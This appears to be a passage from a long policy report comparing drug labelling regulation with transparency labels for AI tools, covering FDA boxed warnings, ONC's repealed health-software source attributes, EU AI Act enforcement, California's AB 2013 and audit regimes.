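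Karen Lasser and colleagues (2006) reported much better compliance in *Adherence to Black Box Warnings for Prescription Medications in Outpatients*. Of 324,548 outpatients, 0.7% received a prescription that violated a boxed warning, and fewer than 1% of the patients given such a prescription were harmed as a result. The 0.7% is low partly because it is a share of all patients who received any medicine, while Wagner's figure for missed tests covers only treatments that needed a test.

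These results are encouraging only for the shortest lines on a data label, such as simple prohibitions. A hospital can obey "Do not use for care work" by not buying the tool. "Test on your own patients first" is the more important instruction for many AI tools, but it is like the laboratory test that doctors skipped half the time.

### The dispute over antidepressants

Readers can also overreact to a label. In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning that antidepressants increase the risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. In 24 pooled trials with about 4,400 patients, about 4% of those on the drugs and 2% of those on placebo had such thoughts or behaviour, and nobody died by suicide. The FDA extended the warning to young adults in 2007. Doctors could still prescribe the drugs, but the FDA wanted them to weigh the risk and watch patients closely.

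*Changes in Antidepressant Use by Young People and Suicidal Behavior After FDA Warnings and Media Coverage* (Lu et al., 2014) compared antidepressant use at 11 health plans after the FDA warnings with the trend before them. By the second year, use was below the trend by 31% among adolescents, 24% among young adults, and 14.5% among older adults, whom the warnings didn't cover. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the researchers used as a stand-in for suicide attempts, were 22% above the trend among adolescents and 34% above it among young adults. Deaths by suicide did not change.

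In *Study Findings on FDA Antidepressant Warnings and Suicide Attempts in Young People*, Catherine Barber, Deborah Azrael and Matthew Miller (2014) objected to using the billing code for these poisonings as a stand-in for suicide attempts. The code misses most attempts and includes some accidents, and other national data on self-harm showed no matching rise. Glen Spielmans and colleagues (2020) defended the boxed warning in *Duty to Warn*, arguing that the evidence for it came from randomised trials, while the evidence against it came mostly from weaker studies of whole populations.

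Stephen Soumerai and colleagues (2024) replied with *Intended and Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*, a review of 34 studies, 11 of which met their design standards. Only one of the 11 measured whether doctors watched more closely for suicidal thoughts, and it found no increase. Several found fewer visits, diagnoses and treatments for depression, followed by more poisonings and suicide deaths. Soumerai and Lu worked on both the review and the 2014 study, so the two aren't independent.

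The fall in prescribing is better established than any rise in suicide attempts. Even on its own, it is a problem for label designers, because the FDA asked doctors to monitor patients more closely and they prescribed less instead. A label on the melanoma detector could have a similar effect. If it warned that the training data included few images of dark skin, a clinic might stop using the detector on dark-skinned patients. Whether those patients would be better off depends on how well the clinic's doctors find melanomas without it, which the clinic can't learn from any description of the training data.

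### The drug facts box

Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch, doctors at Dartmouth, thought part of the trouble was that the numbers people need are hard to find on labels. Their "drug facts box" is a one-page summary of a drug's purpose, with a small table comparing its benefits and side effects with those of a placebo or another drug.

*Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms* (2009) reports two randomised trials of a drug facts box, one on heartburn drugs (231 participants) and one on drugs that prevent heart attacks and strokes (219 participants). The researchers recruited American adults aged 35 to 70 by dialling random telephone numbers, and posted each person two real drug advertisements. One group got the advertisements with the usual page of small print, and the other got them with a facts box instead.

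| Result | With the box | With the small print |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that one heartburn drug was "a lot more effective" | 70% | 8% |
| Knew that the two drugs had similar side effects | 80% | 38% |
| Would choose the more effective drug if both were free | 68% | 31% |
| Gave the right size for the benefit of a statin | 72% | 9% |

These are very large effects for a change of layout. Most people in the small-print group overestimated the statin's benefit, many by a factor of ten or more. But the participants were members of the public making an imaginary choice, and about half of those invited didn't take part. The researchers also put the box in front of participants and asked questions about it. The trials show that people can use a good summary once they are reading it, but not whether a busy professional would look for one.

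*Communicating Uncertainties About Prescription Drugs to the Public* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2011) reports a larger online trial with 2,944 adults. Participants chose between a drug shown to prevent heart attacks and one shown only to lower cholesterol. The first drug was chosen by 59% of participants who were given only these facts, and by 71% of those also told that lower cholesterol doesn't always mean fewer heart attacks.

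The software that used medical costs as a stand-in for illness had much the same flaw as the cholesterol drug. A label for it would probably work better if "trained to predict total medical costs" came with a sentence explaining that some very sick people have low medical costs.

### The 31 source attributes

The closest thing to a large trial of a compulsory AI label took place in American health-record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, certifies this software. Companies can choose whether to seek certification, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. In January 2024 ONC published the HTI-1 rule, which required certified software to supply 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool that came with it. Companies had until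 31 December 2024 to comply.

The source attributes fall into nine groups.

| Group | Number | What the company had to give | Could be marked unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Developer, source of funding, what the output means | None |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients, users and role in decisions | None |
| Uses to avoid | 2 | Unsuitable tasks and populations; known risks and limits | None |
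| Development and inputs | 4 | Who was in the training data, whether it suits the setting, use of inputs such as race | None |
| Fairness process | 2 | Steps taken to reduce bias | None |
| External validation | 4 | Where, by whom and on which patients somebody tested the tool elsewhere | All 4 |
| Measured performance | 5 | Accuracy and fairness, on the developer's data and on outside data; studies of outcomes | 3 |
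| Maintenance | 4 | How the developer monitors the tool; results on local data | 2 |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates and corrects the tool | Both |

On paper, this label was better than most schemes that cover training data. It combined a description of the data with test results, and it covered the patients in the data as well as the data's sources. But according to ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), software could indicate that no information was available for 11 of the 31 attributes, including every one on external validation. A hospital considering Epic's first sepsis model would have needed the external validation items most. No attribute explicitly required the developer to define what counted as a right answer either, so Epic could have described the output as "risk of sepsis" without mentioning billing codes.

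ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that companies had to supply the attributes for any predictive tool included in their certified product, even if another firm had built it. They had much more freedom over where to display this information. The software only had to give access to what ONC calls "a limited set of identified users", so a company could have complied with a page that only a few administrators could open. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) overstates the requirement when it describes a duty to show the information to clinicians at the point of care.

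### Why ONC dropped the requirement

ONC proposed abolishing the requirement on 29 December 2025, two days before its first anniversary, as part of a wider rule called HTI-5. The California Department of Justice (2026) opposed the change in a letter signed by Attorney General Rob Bonta. The letter quotes ONC's reasoning and answers it point by point.

ONC said it had found no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a single source attribute, and that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background for such information. Bonta replied that providers had told state investigators the opposite. In an inquiry that began in 2022, many California hospitals had reported that trade secrecy hid how their tools worked and that they relied on vendors' own assurances that the tools were unbiased. This is decent evidence that hospitals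 lacked information, but the inquiry began more than two years before the label became compulsory, so it can't show that the label provided that information.

Bonta also cited the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. About 90% of the roughly 150 members who answered its survey rated transparency as important, and 36 health systems had deployed the coalition's version of a model card. Members of a coalition for trustworthy AI are likely to say that transparency matters, so the health systems' use of the card, which took effort, is stronger evidence than the survey.

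ONC also argued that the benefits it had forecast for HTI-1 had not appeared, and that no published research showed hospitals choosing or using AI any better. Bonta answered that ONC had no evidence of failure either, and that if some providers found the model cards hard to use, ONC should improve them.

Software companies had also complained that the rule was unfair, because firms outside the certification programme could sell similar tools without a label. Bonta replied that nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals use certified software, so ONC's standards influence the whole market. That is true, but a company that has to publish its tool's weaknesses may still lose sales to a competitor that doesn't, and the buyer may end up with the worse tool. Requiring labels from every seller would solve the problem, but ONC couldn't do that through a certification scheme.

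ONC expected lighter rules to encourage innovation, but Bonta thought it had ignored the cost to hospitals. A federal civil rights rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision tools use inputs such as race, sex or disability, and the label gave them this information.

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026), a professional body with more than 6,000 members, argued in its comment that the label's main purpose was never to help a doctor at the bedside. Health systems have committees that decide which AI tools to adopt and how staff should use them, and those committees already ask vendors for model cards. AMIA also reported that its physician members wouldn't trust a tool unless they could see how its developer had trained it, even if they didn't always look.

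AMIA thought the proposal came too early because one year had produced too little evidence to tell whether the label was effective. It pointed out that companies had already paid to build the label and now faced only the cost of keeping it up to date. It also asked what literature review or monitoring ONC had used to conclude that the requirement didn't work.

ONC abolished the requirement anyway. The final rule was published on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, an official summary for Congress. By then, the label will have been compulsory for three days less than two years.

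In the opening pages of its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC says it aims to run the programme "in the least burdensome manner that supports an administration's policy goals". It promises to help doctors and hospitals by removing "burdensome and unnecessary requirements", which would give software companies more time for their customers' needs.

*Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), Nonalgorithmic's essay on the final rule, reports three reasons for removing the label: clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the civil rights rule. A large majority of commenters had opposed the change. Some argued, as AMIA did, that the real readers were the teams responsible for governance, purchasing and safety.

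ONC expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion in total, but only part of that saving comes from the label, because the rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven others.

ONC was more receptive to comments on privacy and security. It had proposed to remove all 13 criteria on these subjects but kept them after most commenters objected. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investor newsletter that approves of the rule, reports one of the objections: small and rural providers feared they lacked the bargaining power to get these features written into their contracts. Gayed thinks it sensible to keep requirements for security, which buyers can't easily check, and to let the market settle how a company explains its AI. But a rural hospital can't easily check a model's training data either, and it has no more bargaining power over sepsis software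 than over encryption.

### Experiments with model cards and AI labels

Participants in the dispute over HTI-5 relied heavily on what people say they want. AMIA cited an American Medical Association survey in which 78% of physicians said it would be useful to know how an AI tool's performance is monitored, and 72% said the same of performance and validation data. Doctors would probably give similar answers about the full text of a drug label, whether or not they read it. Experiments that record what people do when they are given documentation, or when it is changed, are better evidence, though most have been small or have studied people other than doctors.

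Karen Boyd's *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021) is the most relevant study on training data. Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical problems, asked them to build a model with it, and had them think aloud as they worked. Eleven of them also received a datasheet. They consulted it, and they raised ethical problems earlier and more often than the others. This supports the hope that documentation makes people think. But the result may not extend to hospital staff, because engineers know how to work with data and these engineers had an experimenter watching them, which gave them a reason to read.

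In *Systematic Analysis of 32,111 AI Model Cards Characterizes Documentation Practice in AI*, Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) examined the cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training more reliably than the sections on limitations and evaluation. The researchers then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and weekly downloads of those models rose somewhat. Documentation therefore seems to affect which model people choose, but more downloads don't show that people chose better.

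A label can also reassure people without informing them. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) surveyed 302 members of the public and found that a certification label increased their trust in an AI system and their willingness to use it. Whether that is helpful or harmful depends on how reliable the certificate is.

Showing people the data may not help much either. Cheng Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, which reports three experiments with 769 people. They showed participants examples of the faces used to train a system that recognises emotions. In some versions, most of the happy faces were white and most of the unhappy ones were Black. Most participants didn't notice the bias. Participants were more likely to notice it after seeing the system make biased mistakes.

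Doctors may not do much better than the public under time pressure. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians got 73% of the diagnoses right. When they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on, which could have helped them notice that these were the wrong parts. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two groups could have been due to chance. An explanation of one prediction isn't a label, but the experiment gives little reason to expect doctors to spot a faulty model from technical information on the screen during a diagnosis.

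### Failure, bad placement or no measurement

ONC's claim that the source attributes lack readers is weaker than it sounds, because the absence of public evidence is consistent with no readers or with thousands. Vendors could count how often people open a page in their software, and ONC relied on usage counts elsewhere in the same proposal (Federal Register, 2025). It defended removing another requirement by citing vendors' test reports for 2024, which show, for example, that Epic's customers used one feature to check 66 million medications against patients' records. ONC cited no equivalent count for the source attributes, and the 2024 reports were unlikely to contain one, because companies had until the last day of that year to comply.

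The obvious explanation is therefore that nobody measured. This counts against ONC's conclusion but only partly helps the label's supporters. Bonta's letter includes no example of a hospital that turned down a tool, changed an alert or ran an extra test because of a source attribute. If the label had often changed decisions, somebody would probably have described a case during the public consultation on abolishing it.

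Placement probably mattered as well. If AMIA is right about the intended readers, most doctors had no reason to open the label, so a low count of views during care would be weak evidence against the label. A hospital might need only five people to read it once, before buying the tool. Drug labels also work partly through intermediaries. Pharmacists check prescriptions against them, hospital committees use them to decide which drugs to stock, and software companies turn their warnings into alerts. Section 12 of the Ambien label might also fail ONC's test of whether clinicians open the document during care.

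But moving the information to the bedside might not have helped. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that doctors dismissed 49% to 96% of the drug-safety alerts in the studies they reviewed. Doctors would probably also have dismissed thirty-one facts about a model if they were shown each time it raised a sepsis alert. A doctor might use one line, such as "not tested on patients under 18", if it appeared only when the patient was under 18.

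The committees look like better readers, although not every hospital has one that does this work. Paige Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and most of those hospitals got the models from their health-record company. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had checked them for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked them for bias. Staff who run such checks can use the training dates and patient mix on a label. At a hospital that runs no checks, the label might be the only information anyone has about the model, but probably no one there has time to read it.

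The claim that such labels don't work has the least support. HTI-1 was a test of one design, for less than two years, in software whose vendors could put the label almost anywhere and leave the results of outside tests blank. Dusetzina and her colleagues found that drug warnings often took effect late, after the FDA had repeated them. But the drug evidence gives no reason to think that 31 equally prominent facts would have changed much if ONC had waited. The most effective warnings were short and told doctors what to avoid, and the facts box was effective with only a few numbers.

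A future rule could include fairly inexpensive ways to measure whether professionals read labels and act on them. A regulator could require vendors to report how many people opened the label and what their jobs were. It could also introduce the label requirement at some hospitals a year before others, then compare how many tools each group rejected, restricted or tested locally. Page views alone would not show whether labels affect decisions, since a committee can read a label carefully and then buy the tool anyway.

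A rougher comparison will be possible from 28 December. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again whenever the vendor updates a model. Large hospital systems can probably insist on this, and researchers could compare their choices with those of hospitals that no longer receive the information. The two groups will also differ in money and expertise, so it will be hard to tell how much of any difference in their choices comes from the label.

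## Who checks the label: the FDA's powers and those of AI regulators

A hospital that writes the 31 attributes into its contract still has to trust the vendor to report them accurately. A doctor depends less on the drug manufacturer's word, because FDA staff have compared the label with the trials behind it and could have kept the drug off the market if the two didn't match. AI authorities have some of the FDA's powers but mostly lack the power to withhold permission to sell. In Europe, they can impose much larger fines than American drug law provides for a false label.

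### How the FDA makes a label reliable

The FDA's powers rest on section 355 of title 21 of the U.S. Code, which bars anyone from shipping a new drug across state lines without an approved application. The law also puts the burden of proof on the company. The FDA must refuse a drug if tests show that it is unsafe or if the agency has too little information to tell. AI developers usually bear no such burden and can sell a product that nobody has tested on older people.

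Section 355(b) then requires the company to submit full reports of the studies on safety and effectiveness, a list of the drug's components, a description of how the company makes it, and a specimen of the proposed label. According to eCFR's *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, the FDA may refuse an application that leaves out a study the company sponsored without explaining the omission. A company that ran five trials therefore risks refusal if it submits only the best two without explanation. Nothing in California's AB 2013 stops an AI developer from leaving out unfavorable studies in this way.

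The company and the FDA then negotiate the label's wording. RAPS's *Pharmaceutical Labeling in the US*, a chapter from a professional society for regulatory staff, describes how they work on an editable copy, while the company also files a copy with annotations that link to the source documents in the application. The annotated copy would be easy to adapt for AI. Each line of a data label could link to the record that supports it, even if only an inspector could open the link.

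The FDA also has staff who specialise in labels. Brodsky (2017) reports that each of the 16 divisions that review prescription drugs had an associate director for labelling, and that staff checked the format of labels against a list of 41 items. The source is *CDER's Review of Prescribing Information*, a presentation by an FDA labelling official speaking in a personal capacity.

The FDA has more leverage than the company when they negotiate a label. The agency aims to return its comments on the label at month 8.25 of a ten-month review, according to FDA Law Blog's *When FDA Makes You An Offer You Can't Refuse* (2021). RAPS says they usually arrive four to six weeks before the deadline for a decision. By then the company may have a sales force waiting, and each week of negotiation delays its revenue. The FDA also discourages companies from printing labels early, because the text can change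 until the approval letter arrives. If only minor faults remain in the text, the agency can approve the drug on condition that the company makes the changes "exactly as directed".

If the faults are larger, the agency can refuse an application. Under section 355(d), one ground for refusal is that the proposed label is "false or misleading in any particular". The label also determines what the company has to prove, since the FDA judges safety and effectiveness under the conditions of use that the label suggests. A company that claims more therefore needs more evidence. When the FDA turns down an application, it sends the company a letter listing the faults. The company can correct them and resubmit, withdraw, or ask for a hearing. It can eventually go to a federal appeals court, but the court must accept the FDA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

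Reviewers work largely from documents, so the agency must also be able to check whether they are accurate. Section 374 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code lets inspectors enter drug factories and examine records. Since December 2022 it has also explicitly allowed them to visit the places where a company or its contractors ran and analysed the trials, copy the records, and use the computer systems that hold them. For a melanoma detector, the equivalent would be an inspector opening the annotation files to see whether dermatologists or students had labelled the moles.

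The FDA can refuse to approve a drug if the company refuses an inspection. This power matters most abroad, where American officials can't enter a site without permission. The FDA will accept an application based only on foreign trials if, among other things, it can validate the data, through an on-site inspection where it thinks one is needed. If it can't validate the data, those trials alone won't support approval. A company that wants approval therefore has a reason to let inspectors in without a warrant.

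After approval, the law on misbranding applies. Under U.S. Code's *Misbranded drugs and devices* (section 352), a drug is misbranded if its labelling is false or misleading in any particular, lacks adequate directions or warnings, or gives required information too little prominence for ordinary people to notice and understand. U.S. Code's *Prohibited acts* (section 331) bans the shipment of misbranded drugs. U.S. Code's *Injunction proceedings*, which covers sections 332 and 333, lets courts order a company to stop and sets the criminal penalties. A first offence carries up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both, and prosecutors don't have to prove intent. An intent to defraud or mislead raises the maximum to three years and $10,000. Other federal law allows higher fines, but the sums in the drug statute would do little to deter a large manufacturer.

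Under section 355(e), the FDA can take a drug off the market by withdrawing its approval after notice and a hearing. It can do so if new evidence shows that the drug is unsafe or ineffective, if the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact, or if the company fails to correct a misleading label within a reasonable time. If there is an imminent hazard to public health, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend approval at once and hold the hearing afterwards, but can't delegate that decision.

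Even with these powers, the FDA sometimes lets labels omit important facts. In *Lost in Transmission* (2009), Schwartz and Woloshin, who designed the drug facts box, looked at the sleeping pill Lunesta. In its largest long trial, patients on the drug reported falling asleep 15 minutes faster and sleeping 37 minutes longer than those on placebo, but on average they still met the criteria for insomnia. The FDA's review included these figures, but the label stated only that Lunesta was better than placebo. That statement was true and the agency had checked it, but it was not much use to a doctor without the figures.

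### What AI authorities can do

The table compares these powers with those of AI authorities in December 2026. The column on high-risk systems describes rules the EU has adopted but companies don't yet have to follow.

| Power | FDA, drugs | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models | California's AB 2013 | US certified health software | US federal release scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
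| Block sale until review | Yes (§ 355(a)) | Only where an outside body must assess the system | No | No | No, certification is optional | Officially no |
| See the evidence | With every application (§ 355(b)) | On request, including the datasets | Can request documents and test the model | None in the law | No routine review of training records | Gets the model for testing |
| Settle the wording | Yes (21 CFR 314.105) | No | Sets a template | Sets 12 topics | Sets 31 headings, until 28 December | No label |
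| Refuse over a false label | Yes (§ 355(d)) | An outside body can refuse a certificate | No | No | No review of whether the facts are true | No label |
| Inspect premises | Yes (§ 374) | Yes, within the EU | Mainly tests of the model | None in the law | Checks on certified software | Classified tests of the model |
| Punish false statements | Prison, fines, injunctions (§§ 332, 333) | Fines of up to 3% of turnover | Fines of up to 3% of turnover | Probably through consumer law | Loss of certification | No label to enforce |
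| Remove the product | Yes (§ 355(e)) | Yes | Yes | Only through a court | Can end certification | Used export controls in June |

### High-risk systems in the EU

For most high-risk uses listed in the EU's AI Act, including hiring, credit and education, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. It checks that its quality-management system meets the Act's requirements, reviews its own technical file, and confirms that it built the system as the file describes. It then signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and enters the system in the EU database. Nobody outside the company has to review the file before the first customer uses the system.

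Outside assessors, called notified bodies, check some AI systems. Providers of remote biometric identification need this assessment unless they have followed official technical standards, and makers of many medical devices that contain AI need it too. Notified bodies are mostly private firms, designated by a national authority and paid by the manufacturer. Their assessment is the nearest European equivalent to FDA approval. Under the 2026 amendments, each designation specifies the types of AI a body may assess, so that a body can't certify types outside its competence, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes.

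Once a system is on sale, Article 74 gives national authorities full access to the provider's documentation and to the training, validation and test datasets, remotely if need be. They can also get the source code, but only if they need it to judge whether the system complies and have exhausted the other ways of checking. In one respect this is better than a drug-style file, because an official can count the women in the dataset instead of relying on the provider's count. But a European authority has to decide to look, and will do so only after a complaint or an accident or as part of a spot check, whereas the FDA receives the evidence for every new drug.

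Which authority supervises a system depends on who made the underlying model. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), under the amendments the AI Office, part of the European Commission, alone supervises most systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. If a company built a CV-screening tool on its own language model, the AI Office would supervise the tool. The tool in the earlier example used another company's model, so a national authority would be responsible.

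The AI Office's new powers are close to those of an FDA inspector. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, its officials can enter a company's premises, copy data and records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. The office can also appoint independent auditors and recover its costs from a company that has broken the rules. But it can enter only premises inside the EU, and many of the companies it supervises keep their data and engineers in America or China. It can't withhold approval until they cooperate, so it has to rely on requests, fines and the threat of removing the product later.

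A provider that breaks the rules on data or instructions can be fined €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and one that misleads an authority can be fined €7.5 million or 1%. Smaller companies pay the lower figure in each case. *Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that the AI Office can charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues. Under Article 75a, a company may decline a "simple request" for information, but if it answers, it risks a fine for giving incorrect or misleading information.

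None of this helps a buyer yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which lawyers call the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for listed high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national authorities and assessment bodies needed to check compliance.

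The delay also rewards companies that sell early. According to Orrick, the rules will cover a listed system that was on the market before December 2027 only if the provider substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not they are modified. The CV-screening tool in the earlier example could therefore stay on sale to private insurers indefinitely without an official technical file, as long as its maker didn't substantially modify it. This gives the maker a reason to avoid retraining the tool on newer data, even if that would improve it. Many AI companies update their products too often to benefit from the exemption, but an authority will have to decide in each case whether a change was substantial.

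### General-purpose models in the EU

The rules for general-purpose models are further along. Providers of new models have had to provide documentation and publish a summary of their training content since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The enforcement provisions, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, let the Commission request documents and information. It can also test a model itself and, in serious cases, require a provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

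Nobody has to approve a training-data summary before the model goes on sale. Under the AI Act's preamble, the AI Office's later copyright checks should cover whether the provider has published a summary and has a copyright policy, without going through the training data work by work. That limit is sensible when the data runs to trillions of words, but it means a provider could omit a source and an official might have no particular reason to notice.

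It is unclear whether the Omnibus strengthened these powers. *Digital Omnibus on AI* says the new powers allow the AI Office to fine providers of general-purpose models, but Article 75a refers to AI systems, such as a hiring tool or a chatbot. The distinction matters because most training data goes into the model. If the same company made a chatbot and its model, an inspector would presumably want to see the data behind both. If another company supplied the model, the inspector may have to use the separate provisions for model providers.

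### California, certified software and Washington

California's AB 2013 has no approval stage and sets no penalty of its own. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, the state would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful business practices. A state Assembly committee pointed to that law, and the state's Justice Department has asked for money from the law's fund to monitor disclosures. The law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and a court would decide how many violations a missing web page amounts to.

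AB 2013 also gives officials no special right to see the training data. They can check online whether a developer has posted a summary and covered the twelve required topics, but they would have to open an investigation under general state powers to find out whether the summary is true. Developers must still publish summaries while xAI challenges the law in a federal appeals court.

ONC's label for health-record software had a different weakness. Certifiers had to establish that the software could supply the 31 facts, but nobody compared those facts with the patient records used in training, the way an FDA statistician would compare a drug label with the drug's trials. If a vendor had exaggerated the diversity of the patients in its training data, the person most likely to find out, years later, was a researcher at a customer's hospital.

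In an executive order signed in June 2026, President Trump asked developers of the most advanced AI models to give the government early access, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic could offer them again from 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The article concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

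This is a kind of gate, and for a few weeks it was stronger than anything in the EU. But it is much less open than the FDA's. In early November, the Trump administration was still declining to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The tests also mainly concern hacking and do not cover training data.

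The AI Now Institute wrote in 2024 that AI companies faced no equivalent to the FDA's control over entry to the market. Except for medical devices, that is still true of the hiring, credit and hospital software that most people mean by high-risk AI, though it is no longer quite true of the most advanced American models.

### How much companies disclose in practice

If requiring approval before sale itself produces disclosure, products that need approval should come with better accounts of their data than products that don't. AI medical devices offer a test of this, because the FDA has to clear or authorise most of them before sale but has never made a description of the training data a standard part of the label.

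John Lin and colleagues (2025) reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 691 AI devices cleared up to 2023 in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. The summaries gave no training-data size in 53% of cases and no demographic information in 95.5%. Only six devices had results from a randomised trial. Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) found similar gaps in *A Scoping Review of Reporting Gaps in FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices*, which covered 692 devices. Only 3.6% of the summaries reported race or ethnicity, and 81.6% omitted study participants' ages. Both reviews drew on the same public list, so the second adds little independent confirmation. Gerke had already noticed similar gaps in what manufacturers told users.

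So premarket review without a rule on what must be disclosed hasn't produced disclosure in this case. But both reviews counted only what the FDA published, and the agency's reviewers may have seen age and race figures that were never made public. A dermatologist can't use unpublished figures, but if they exist, somebody has checked the device on the dermatologist's behalf.

FDA review is also less demanding for devices than for drugs, which makes the comparison less exact. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, often without a new clinical trial. Drug reviewers would have demanded more studies of these devices, so there would have been more to publish. The lack of studies is a weaker excuse for missing demographics, because a manufacturer that has tested its device on patients generally knows their ages.

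Drug regulation also has the reverse case, a rule on what to disclose where approval doesn't depend on compliance. American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post the results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of finishing. Section 333 allows a fine of up to $10,000, and a further $10,000 a day if the sponsor still hasn't complied 30 days after a notice. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted 41% on time and 64% at all, and the FDA hadn't fined anybody.

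That is a discouraging precedent for a law like AB 2013, because the duty to report was clear, the sponsors already had the results, and an official could have found every missing report with a web search. Still, the requirement was much better than nothing, since results from well over half the trials became public.

The first disclosures under AB 2013 suggest that vague disclosures may be a bigger problem than missing ones. According to Popular AI, OpenAI groups its data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and says it began collecting data around 2018. The groups cover its systems as a whole, so a reader can't tell which sources went into which model. xAI likewise names broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material, so an illustrator can't tell from its disclosure whether it trained on one of her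 drawings.

The trouble with both statements is that they would be difficult to prove false. The law requires a "high-level summary" but doesn't define the term, so California would have to argue that the companies had been too general without specific statutory language to support it. The EU's template is stricter because it requires a list of the main web domains. If a newspaper's server records show heavy traffic from a company's web crawler but the summary doesn't mention its site, the newspaper can at least ask specifically about the omission.

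When the law doesn't require disclosure, companies vary widely in how much they disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 indicators covering their data, models and effects. In the 2025 edition, published that December, the average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happened to their models after release. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14. The 2025 edition also added new indicators and companies, so the lower average doesn't necessarily mean that any one firm had become more secretive.

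IBM's score shows that a developer can describe its data in detail and stay in business, though a firm with more to lose might still choose not to. The index also measures how much a company discloses, with limited means of checking whether the disclosures are true. A detailed but inaccurate account could therefore score well, and an inaccurate summary could likewise look complete under the EU template.

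### Audits

A government that doesn't want to require regulatory approval could require an independent audit instead. The auditor would check the label against the data and sign it if it is accurate, so the regulator would need few experts of its own. How well this works depends on who hires the auditor and what the auditor examines.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone that it had no permission to use. TÜV Rheinland, which had certified the company's quality system, reviewed its paperwork and visited by appointment, and staff hid the silicone before each visit. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that medical device certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, though they had to act on signs that something was wrong. EU law has since required unannounced audits of device makers.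 An AI auditor who reads a datasheet but never opens the dataset is in much the same position as a device certifier who reads a purchasing policy but never checks the materials.

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers who use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and post a summary. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports. The law lets employers decide whether their tool plays a large enough part in hiring to be covered, so an outsider can't tell whether a missing report means a violation, a tool outside the law, or no tool at all.

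The city's own checks were also light. New York's State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Enforcement depended on complaints from applicants, few of whom would have known that software had ranked them.

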